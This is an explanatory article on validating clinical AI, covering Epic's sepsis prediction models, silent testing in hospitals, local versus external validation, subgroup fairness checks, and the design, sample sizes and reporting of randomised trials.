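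The pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model comes from three studies. Two of them covered overlapping periods at Michigan, so the figure counts many patients twice. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Because the results varied so much between hospitals, the pooled figure is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one of them.

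Hospitals continued to adopt version 1 after the Michigan study, including Harris Health in Houston, which switched it on a year and a half later, in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the next 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV 7.6%. Among septic patients with an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

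Epic, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested its first-generation models. The company pointed to a newer study of its current sepsis model.

### Version 2

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said it had changed its definition of sepsis to the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 requires new organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which researchers identify from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Version 2 combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

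*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the study that Epic pointed to, was published in February 2026. It covers 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including emergency visits that did not lead to admission. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, so hospitals had again adopted the model before anyone published an independent test across several health systems. This time the results agreed with the developer's AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites, which Epic had reported to the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting.

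To compare the four systems, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Septic patients excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

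For every 1,000 encounters, these settings would correctly flag about 25 patients at Michigan and wrongly flag about 160. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, they would correctly flag about 11 and wrongly flag about 40.

A threshold copied from another hospital may perform very differently. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have fewer alerts but would catch less than 60% of its cases, and probably much less. If Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but also get many more false alerts. With Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, three of the systems would catch more than 60% of cases and Michigan would catch less. The thresholds probably differ partly because all four systems had fine-tuned the model, so their scores came from four somewhat different models. A hospital therefore has to set the threshold using its own patients, and set it again if it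 refits the model. The study also cannot show how well version 2 works without fine-tuning.

The last row of the table needs explanation. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until the results of a complete blood count are available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. No model could have given them much warning, but the 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that a hospital could expect the alerts to catch.

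### How much better version 2 is

The 0.63 from 2021 and the 0.82 to 0.92 from 2026 are not directly comparable, because the studies used different definitions of sepsis and different kinds of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much both can matter. It reports a silent test of a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and few of those patients were ever at risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

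The four-system study offers a fairer comparison because version 1 kept running in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured it up to the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 before orders for antibiotics or cultures, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 before the first lactate order, so version 2 may still depend partly on what doctors already suspect.

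Version 2's alerts were live in all four systems, so an alert could have prompted the orders for cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so a large effect is unlikely.

The improvement only helps hospitals that switch. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1.

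### Counting stays or counting predictions

Most of the AUROCs above use a single score for each hospital stay, usually the highest one before sepsis began. But staff respond to alerts one at a time, without knowing how the stay will end. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation per stay with evaluation per prediction, using version 2 in the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. This was a silent test, and the hospitals had not fine-tuned the model. The data covered 31,951 stays, including emergency visits, and 1,049 of these stays involved sepsis.

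For the first analysis, the researchers counted each stay once. If the patient developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. Otherwise, they took the highest score of the entire stay. For the second, they went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

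| | Each stay counts once | Every prediction counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

Counting stays flatters the model in several ways:

- It uses knowledge of the future. The researchers know which eight hours to look at because they know when sepsis began, which a nurse reading an alert does not.
- It discards some false alerts in septic patients. If a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Friday, the Monday alert disappears from the calculation.
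- It merges repeated alerts. A patient who never develops sepsis but stays above the threshold for two days counts as one false positive, although staff could see dozens of alerts.
- Patients without sepsis usually leave quickly. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so most had little time to trigger a false alert.

When predictions are counted, the result depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to be true. In the four-system study, with the thresholds unchanged, there were 24 to 69 alerts for each true one if sepsis had to begin within 4 hours, 21 to 35 if it had to begin within 12 hours, and 4 to 8 if it could begin at any time before the end of the stay. The 4-hour limit suits a hospital that wants staff to rush to the bedside, while the longest suits one that only wants a list of patients to watch, since an alert two days early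 isn't really false for that purpose. Version 1 showed the same pattern at Michigan, where clinicians would assess 8 patients per case if they responded only to the first alert of each stay, and 109 if they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the next four hours.

### Why the Tufts result is so low

The AUROC of 0.62 is far below other prediction-level results for version 2. The four-system study found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an 8-hour limit. Those hospitals had adapted the model to their own patients. Tufts had not, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that doing so would have improved the model's performance. Tufts is also a single regional system. But neither difference seems enough to explain the gap, because when each stay counted once, the unadapted model's AUROC of 0.86 was well within the range of the four adapted models.

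The method of calculation probably explains much of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. The other studies appear to have pooled predictions from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began within the first 12 hours, and scores reached the alert threshold far more often in the first two hours than later. Pooling raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores early in a stay, when sepsis is more common, even if the model cannot rank newly arrived patients by risk. Averaging by hour removes this effect. Nobody has yet applied both calculations to the same patients, so the size of the effect is unknown.

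The studies' results are much more consistent for workload. Tufts had 24 false alerts for every true one, or about 25 alerts per true alert, which is within the range of 21 to 35 that the four systems had with a 12-hour limit.

### Silencing alerts

Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after each one, as in the Sepsis Watch test. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour silence substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were still false. Muting can also hide useful alerts. If a patient triggers an alert at 6 am and becomes septic at 3 pm, that alert counts as false because sepsis began nine hours later, and an eight-hour silence blocks any further alert until 2 pm, an hour before onset.

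When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this kind of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. That figure may exaggerate the harm, since a nurse who assessed the patient at 6 am may well keep a closer watch afterwards, and the AUROC does not measure that. A hospital should still test the model together with its muting rule, because the accuracy of the raw scores is a poor guide to that of the alerts staff will see.

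Too many alerts can lead staff to ignore them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload.

### Whether patients benefit

None of these validations measured whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes. Clinicians in the four-system study saw version 2's alerts, but the study had no comparison group without them. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. They consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who are more alert to sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. A randomised study in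 MetroHealth's emergency department provides stronger evidence. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) covered it before version 2 existed. Patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner and, MetroHealth reported, spent more days alive and out of hospital.

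## Testing a model silently in the hospital that will use it

Two of the studies of Epic's second sepsis model, at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine, were silent tests. Any hospital can run one before it relies on a model, and the results apply to its own patients and computer systems. Because the model's output is hidden, an alert cannot prompt clinicians to place the orders that later count as signs of the outcome.

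### The steps

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe the software with which Stanford Health Care runs silent tests inside its Epic record system. In outline, a test goes like this:

1. Engineers connect the model to live data. Stanford's developers train models on a research database, which is several processing steps away from the live record system, so someone has to match each of the model's inputs to a live field.
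2. They choose when the model runs. It can run at an event, such as a doctor signing an order, or at fixed intervals for a whole ward.
3. They hide the output from everyone treating the patients.
4. The software stores each prediction with the time, the patient's identifier and the input values that the model received.
5. The team waits for the outcomes. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, this takes at least 30 days from discharge. A second program then looks up each outcome and attaches it to the stored prediction.
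6. Analysts compare predictions with outcomes, using the same measures as in external validation. They also count alerts, failed runs and late results.
7. The hospital sets a threshold and decides whether to go live, repair the model and test it again, or drop it.

Corbin and colleagues silently tested twelve models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal, which could help doctors avoid wasteful tests. For five weeks in early 2023, the models ran whenever a doctor signed an order for one of the tests. All twelve had a lower AUROC than on past Stanford records. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged about 0.05. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the patients or data may have changed since the training period (2015 to 2021), that some data in the research database may not have been available live, and that fields were imperfectly matched.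 They recommend basing the final decision to go live on the silent results.

### What past records hide

In a silent test, the model receives only the data that has arrived by the time it makes a prediction. In a test on past records, it is easy to include later data by mistake. For example, if a hospital collects a blood sample at 6 am and enters the result at 9 am, the test may give the model that result at 6 am. Discharge codes and notes written after the event can leak into earlier predictions in the same way. Yang and colleagues warn that the final values in a database are not a substitute for what was visible at the time.

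A silent test does not stop a model from relying on doctors' suspicions, because the orders that reflect those suspicions, such as one for a lactate test, are already in the record when the model runs. Analysts still have to separately score the predictions made before such orders, as Kamran and colleagues did for Epic's first sepsis model.

Codes and formats also change. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a less specific diagnosis code, a laboratory result in different units and a slightly different database query. Each can change the model's input even though the patient's condition is the same.

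In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent test, where it flagged every kidney. The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85.

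Because they had used the silent data to find the repair, they could not use the same data to test it independently. They retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent test on later patients, in which the AUROC was 0.91.

Some failures have nothing to do with the model's predictions. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for silently testing models that analyse pathology slides, which three institutions have used. The software records whether the system found each eligible case, whether the slide was available, whether the run failed and how long the result took. An ordinary validation study would count a correct result as a success even if it came too late to inform the treatment decision.

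### Setting the threshold

Analysts can use the stored scores to try out thresholds without sending alerts to staff. For each threshold, they count the cases caught and the alerts per shift. In the Sepsis Watch test on past records at Akron City, a threshold of 0.6 would have produced about 10 alerts per eight-hour shift, and a threshold of 0.1 nearly 50. A silent test would show whether those numbers hold on live data, and managers could then consider whether the nurses on duty can handle that many alerts.

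The Epic studies showed why each hospital has to do this for itself, but the results of a threshold can also change over time within one hospital. The Toronto team chose a threshold meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. In the second silent test it caught 97%, but it flagged 46% of the 636 kidneys without an obstruction. A higher threshold would have been closer to what the clinicians had asked for.

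Small changes to a model's threshold may have larger effects than expected. When Bellibatlu and colleagues shifted the threshold of a model built on 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, up to 49% of patients switched between being flagged and not flagged. A hospital that uses its silent data to pick a threshold should therefore check that threshold on patients from the next few weeks.

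*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an NHS project that used its silent period to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety case, the document that explains why the hospital considers the system safe.

### Epilepsy surgery in Cincinnati

Yuan's example of testing on incoming patients was the epilepsy software at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center. Surgery can stop seizures in some children whom drugs do not help, but children wait seven years for it on average. The software reads neurologists' notes and scores how likely each patient is to be a candidate for surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in internal validation. Wissel and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective validation of a machine learning model that uses provider notes*, then ran it for a year on patients with upcoming visits.

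| Measure on incoming patients | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 29% to 99% |
| Specificity | 77% | 64% to 88% |
| PPV | 25% | 7% to 52% |

The intervals are wide for software that scored 4,211 patients. The published percentages and intervals fit a sample of about 58 patients whose true status the specialists had established. In that sample, the software would have flagged 4 of 5 candidates and 12 of 53 other patients. Missing one more candidate would have lowered the sensitivity from 80% to 60%.

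The result applies to a method of updating a model rather than to one frozen model, because the researchers retrained the software every week. The test may also not have been wholly silent. *Automated, machine learning–based alerts increase epilepsy surgery referrals* (Wissel, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) reports that, a year before its later randomised trial, the hospital tried out reminders about 71 patients. That pilot may have overlapped with the validation.

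The test was still useful because it showed that the PPV was lower than the researchers had expected, so they doubled the trial's enrolment period from one year to two. Running the software every week also showed them how much upkeep it needed. *Implementation of Machine Learning Pipelines for Clinical Practice* (Kanbar, Wissel and colleagues, 2022) reports that problems extracting notes from the record system delayed the software in 12 of the first 150 weeks.

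### What other silent tests have measured

Campanella and colleagues report that a 2026 review in *Nature Health* found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which summarises the review, reports that methods varied greatly. Some teams used measures with no clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist. The name also varies, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternatives.

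The tests also tend to be short. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered hospital groups that had introduced models to predict when patients will deteriorate. Their silent tests lasted between two weeks and ten months and averaged 4.4 months.

### Whether local validation could replace external validation

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should make local validation the main test. Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it silently, fine-tune it on the data from the silent run, and keep repeating the validation after deployment.

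They object that external validation often relies on whatever datasets are available. Many models also use information about how a particular hospital works, and there is little reason to expect these models to work as well elsewhere. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

This argument is convincing for a hospital deciding whether to switch on a model it already has. The covid-19 model described earlier needed a local check even after many external ones. Local data can also help to repair a model. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model of severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC was only 0.60 in 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, but rose to 0.75 after local refitting. But an external validation had revealed the problem. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its silent data also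 needs new patients to test the result, as happened in Toronto, and this adds months to the plan.

A hospital choosing a product also needs evidence before it can run a silent test. If it is comparing five products, it cannot easily connect all five to its records, so it has to shortlist them using results from elsewhere.

Staffing is another constraint. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, favour local validation, but even their starting team includes a radiologist, an IT specialist, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead and a contact at the vendor. Someone also has to establish the correct diagnosis for each test case, which can require expert review, pathology results or months of follow-up. For departments without data scientists, Awais and Rehman suggest at least assembling a representative set of local cases, comparing the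 software's output with the radiologists' readings, and checking the results on each major scanner.

The hardest constraint for a small hospital is the number of cases. Only patients who have the outcome contribute to an estimate of sensitivity. With n such patients and a sensitivity of p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's sensitivity is 80%, estimating it with a confidence interval of 70% to 90% requires 62 patients with the outcome, and narrowing the interval to 75% to 85% requires 246. How long the test takes depends on how many such patients the hospital sees. Two rows of the table use real numbers from *Early Identification of Candidates for Epilepsy Surgery* (2024), which tested newer models at two specialist centres. In one year, 41 children and 23 adults had the relevant surgery there.

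| Patients with the outcome per year | Wait for 80% ± 10 points | Wait for 80% ± 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 years | 25 years |
| 23 (adult epilepsy centre) | 2.7 years | 11 years |
| 41 (children's epilepsy centre) | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 500 | 6 weeks | 6 months |

In an average-length silent test (4.4 months), the children's centre would see about 15 surgeries, and the confidence interval would extend about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate. Many hospitals see hundreds of sepsis cases a year, so they can run a useful test in months. For rarer outcomes, the model will probably be out of date before the hospital has seen enough cases to evaluate it.

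Other results come much faster. A thousand patients without the outcome are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 2 percentage points, and a week or two of running may reveal a broken data feed or more alerts than staff can handle. A small hospital can use a silent test to check the data and the workload, but it has to rely mainly on studies from elsewhere for sensitivity. Youssef and colleagues make a good case for adding local validation everywhere, but "replaced" is too strong, because if every hospital tested only for itself and published nothing, small hospitals would have no good estimate of sensitivity.

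### Checking subgroups

A model that works well on average may work badly for some groups. To check, analysts divide the stored predictions by sex, age, ethnicity, insurance or language and calculate sensitivity, specificity, PPV and calibration in each group. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) lists such checks among the core requirements of US ethics boards for silent tests.

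The shortage of cases is worse for subgroups. In Toronto, the model's sensitivity was 97% in boys and 100% in girls, with a reported interval of 100% to 100% for girls. Kwong and colleagues took the subgroup results as support for the model's overall safety, but the data included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. By the standard exact method, detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. If a group accounts for 15% of cases, estimating its sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 410 cases overall, which would take ten years to collect at the children's epilepsy centre. Comparing two groups takes even more cases, because with 62 in each, the difference between their sensitivities is still uncertain by about 14 points either way.

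For the same reason, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Kanbar and colleagues report that race, gender and primary language did not bias the epilepsy software's scores, with p-values above 0.35. They detected no difference in scores, but the software could still be worse at finding candidates in some groups.

Even a very large audit can miss a problem if it uses the wrong outcome. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a widely used US risk score that predicted healthcare spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the score underestimated how much care they needed. The score had passed the usual check of calibration within each group.

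If an audit finds a gap for one group, the hospital can recalibrate the model for that group. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 10% for women, but 15% of them have the outcome. Analysts can raise all the women's predicted risks until they average 15%. The AUROC among the women doesn't change, but more of them will cross the threshold.

The other option is a separate threshold for each group, which trades one kind of inequality for another. In this invented example, the disease is twice as common in group A as in group B:

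| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B, equal sensitivity | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| True alarms | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 90 | 95 | 34 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| PPV | 47% | 30% | 47% |

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, an alarm is less likely to be correct in group B, where the outcome is less common. Raising the threshold for group B can make alarms equally likely to be correct in both groups, but the model then misses 40% of group B's cases instead of 20%. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a proof that the common definitions of fairness conflict in this way whenever the outcome is more frequent in one group than in another, so someone has to decide which kind of error matters more.

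If a model predicts the wrong risks for a group, recalibrating it is usually better than setting a separate threshold, which would leave doctors with misleading numbers. Neither method helps if the model ranks patients within the group badly, and both need enough cases in the group to estimate the correction. Awais and Rehman add that the law may let a hospital adjust a threshold itself, depending on the product, but retraining a commercial model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review.

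### What hidden output cannot show

Clinicians do not see the model's alerts during a silent test, so the test cannot show whether they would notice, believe or act on them. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends that silent tests measure an outcome closely linked to the one that matters, but this still measures only the model's behaviour.

Testing before deployment can also miss practical problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool for clinics in Kenya that uses a large language model and can run silently in the background of a visit. Many clinicians' systems were slow enough to delay its feedback, but the team discovered this only by observing clinicians at work during the rollout.

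In the later randomised trial in Cincinnati, neurologists referred 20 of the 204 patients for whom they received an epilepsy alert (9.8%), compared with 3 of 96 without one (3.1%), though the estimated effect was imprecise. If the silent test's PPV of 25% was about right, about 50 of the 204 were candidates for surgery, so most of the correct alerts led to no referral. Wissel and colleagues had expected referrals at the visit for which they sent the alert, but most came at later visits, so the team had to change its planned analysis.

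## How randomised trials of clinical AI work

In a large enough randomised trial, the patients treated with an AI system and those treated without it will be alike in almost everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A clear difference in their outcomes is then probably due to the system.

### What a trial tests

A drug helps only at the right dose and in the right patients, so a drug trial tests the drug together with its instructions for use. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue that AI also depends on how it is used, and that a trial should therefore test an "intervention ensemble": the model, its threshold, the people who receive the output and what they are meant to do with it. They cite fieldwork that found Sepsis Watch relied heavily on nurses whose job was to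 get the treating teams to respond to it. A hospital that installed the same model without those nurses would be using a different intervention.

For an alert to help a patient, a clinician has to see it, believe it and act on it in time, and the treatment has to work. The overall benefit depends on the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose 2.0% of patients on a ward die of a complication. The model flags 80% of those patients, clinicians see 90% of the alerts and act in time on 70% of the ones they see, and prompt treatment saves half the patients who get it. The system then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%, of the deaths, and the death rate falls to 1.5%. A model that flagged all of those patients would prevent only 32%. If clinicians acted on just 35% of the alerts they saw, the original model would prevent about 13%.

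Real systems fail some patients at each of these steps. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found that clinicians took up only 22% to 30% of passively delivered alerts, which had little effect on outcomes. *Early warning systems* (2019) attributes some of these systems' disappointing results to designers paying too little attention to when alerts arrive. Treatment can fail too. McCradden and colleagues point to computer-aided cancer screening, which reliably finds abnormalities, but many are benign, so some patients get only anxiety and further tests.

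### Whom to randomise

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole sites. Randomising patients allows the smallest trial, and the software can assign each patient to a group on arrival. But the same nurse then cares for patients with and without alerts, and after a month of alerts may look for the same warning signs in everyone. This contamination improves care in the control group and makes the system look less useful than it is.

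Randomising clinicians reduces contamination, although some remains because colleagues talk to one another. Randomising patients makes no sense when the intervention is meant to teach clinicians, because they will apply what they learn to all their patients. UC San Diego Health (2026) describes a study of such an intervention, in which large language models assessed how well emergency staff had treated severe sepsis and gave them targeted feedback.

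Randomising wards or hospitals limits contamination the most. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) describes the cluster trial, which randomises groups of users, as the typical design for AI decision support. Its main drawback is that there are usually few hospitals to randomise, and they may differ in ways that affect the results.

Managers may also be unwilling to leave half their wards without a system they have already bought. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward gets the system, but in random order. Critical Care Reviews summarises one such trial, SCREEN, which tested a sepsis alert in five hospitals. The alert used a simple clinical rule rather than machine learning. The wards were divided into nine groups. After a baseline period, one group switched to visible alerts in each of the nine remaining periods. Until a ward switched, the software generated alerts but hid them.

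The weakness of this design is that most patients with visible alerts come late in the trial. If survival improves in those months for some other reason, such as the end of a flu season, the alerts will look responsible in a simple comparison. Analysts therefore have to adjust for calendar time, which they don't need to do when both groups run side by side throughout.

### How many patients

For an outcome that each patient either has or does not have, the number of patients needed in each arm (each group of the trial) is roughly:

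n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the system. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.5%, as in the example above, takes about 10,800 patients per arm. That would mean about 216 deaths in the arm without the system and 162 in the arm with it.

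The formula assumes that patients are independent of one another. Patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each additional patient provides less new information. A cluster trial therefore needs more patients, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of patients per cluster. The intracluster correlation ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. With 91 patients per cluster and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, so the trial needs about 20,500 patients per arm, in some 225 clusters.

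| What the trial should detect | Unit randomised | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | Patients | 10,800 |
| Deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | Clusters of 91, ρ = 0.01 | 20,500 |
| Deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.75% | Patients | 46,200 |
| Antibiotics within an hour rise from 60% to 68% | Patients | 560 |

Halving the effect on deaths more than quadruples the sample size a trial needs. Researchers who overestimate how often clinicians will act on the alerts can therefore easily run a trial that is much too small.

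Each additional patient in a cluster adds less information than the last. A cluster of m patients provides as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent patients, where ρ is the intracluster correlation, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.01, a hospital counts as at most 100 independent patients, even if it treats 50,000. Ten hospitals would count as at most 1,000, far fewer than the 21,600 the trial needs. A stepped-wedge trial eases this problem because it also compares each ward with itself before and after the switch.

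### Choosing and measuring the outcome

Many trials measure process outcomes because they need fewer patients, as the last row of the table shows. Detecting a gain of eight percentage points in prompt antibiotics takes about a twentieth as many patients as detecting the fall in deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that a cluster trial of a sepsis alert in Thailand found a gain of about this size.

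A process outcome is enough if the system is meant to improve the process itself. BoneXpert, which McCradden and colleagues discuss, estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray and saves radiologists time. A trial that showed this saving, with no loss of accuracy, would answer the main question. A sepsis alert is meant to improve survival, so showing that patients received antibiotics earlier would not be enough.

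Researchers also have to decide whose outcomes to count. Alerts can lead to extra diagnoses of mild sepsis, which may have biased the before-and-after study of Epic's alerts. These extra diagnoses can distort even a randomised trial if it counts deaths only among patients diagnosed with sepsis. It is safer to count deaths among everyone admitted, or among everyone whose score crossed the threshold. The second option requires the software to score control patients too and hide the scores, as it did in SCREEN.

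Clinicians cannot be blind to an alert that they have to read, a limitation that Ceccarelli and colleagues call inherent to the field. It matters most when the outcome is subjective, such as user satisfaction or pain, and least when it is death. Researchers can still hide group assignments from whoever judges the outcome. They can sometimes blind the users too, if the software's output looks like a colleague's. One trial that Yuan cites did this with estimates of heart function, some by sonographers and some by AI.

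Finally, the researchers should freeze the software, or at least record every change to it. If a vendor updates the model halfway through, the result is an average over two versions, the earlier of which is no longer sold. This is a particular problem with large language models, because their behaviour also depends on the standing instructions (the system prompt) and on settings that the hospital may not control. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17 of 74 trial reports fully described which version the researchers had used.

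### Reporting guidelines

Three checklists set out what researchers should tell their readers.

- DECIDE-AI is for the first small-scale use of a decision-support system in live care, before a full trial. It asks how clinicians actually used the system, how it fitted into their work, and what errors and safety problems came up.
- SPIRIT-AI is for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts. It asks them to specify in advance such things as the software version, the input data and how the output will affect care.
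- CONSORT-AI is for the report of a finished trial. It dates from 2020 and, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, adds 11 items to the general CONSORT checklist. Researchers should state, for example, how they handled poor-quality inputs, what skills users needed and what mistakes the system made.

The general checklist has other extensions, and one trial may need several. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reported a cluster trial following the general checklist and its extensions for AI, cluster trials and pragmatic trials (those run under everyday conditions).

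A poor trial can satisfy every item, because the checklists cover only what researchers report. But without those details, nobody can repeat the trial or tell whether its result applies to the product on sale. In a 2022 review that Yuan cites, Plana and colleagues found 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare. None met every item of CONSORT-AI, though some predated the checklist.

Reporting has since improved, but unevenly. In a later review of 65 trials, cited by Ko and colleagues, the typical trial complied with 90% of the checklist. Ko and colleagues' own review of generative AI found much weaker reporting on the technical items. Only 36% of the reports fully described an analysis of the system's errors, and none fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality inputs. Ko and colleagues attribute part of this to the checklist, which was written for conventional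 AI. It covers details such as image resolution, which mean little for a chatbot, but omits the system prompt.

### How many trials there are

Nobody has a complete count of these trials, because each review defines AI and healthcare differently. Ceccarelli and colleagues included 54 trials from a search that ran to January 2026, but they cite an earlier review with broader criteria that had found 86 by 2023. Ko and colleagues found 73 trials of generative AI alone, published by April 2026. Another review had found only five published trials of large language models in healthcare by the end of 2024.

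Randomised trials are still a small part of the research on clinical AI. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 scoping review, only 5.8% of the records involved a randomised evaluation.

Of the 54 trials, 40 had a positive result on their main outcome, 9 found no difference, 4 were mixed and 1 was negative. These results are less impressive than they sound, because several of the positive ones concerned process outcomes or how much patients engaged with an app. In 12 trials the control group got nothing or went on a waiting list, and the median follow-up was about 12 weeks. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* says that few of the models tested in randomised trials have shown clinically meaningful benefits. Both findings can be right, because a statistically significant gain on a trial's chosen outcome may matter little to patients.

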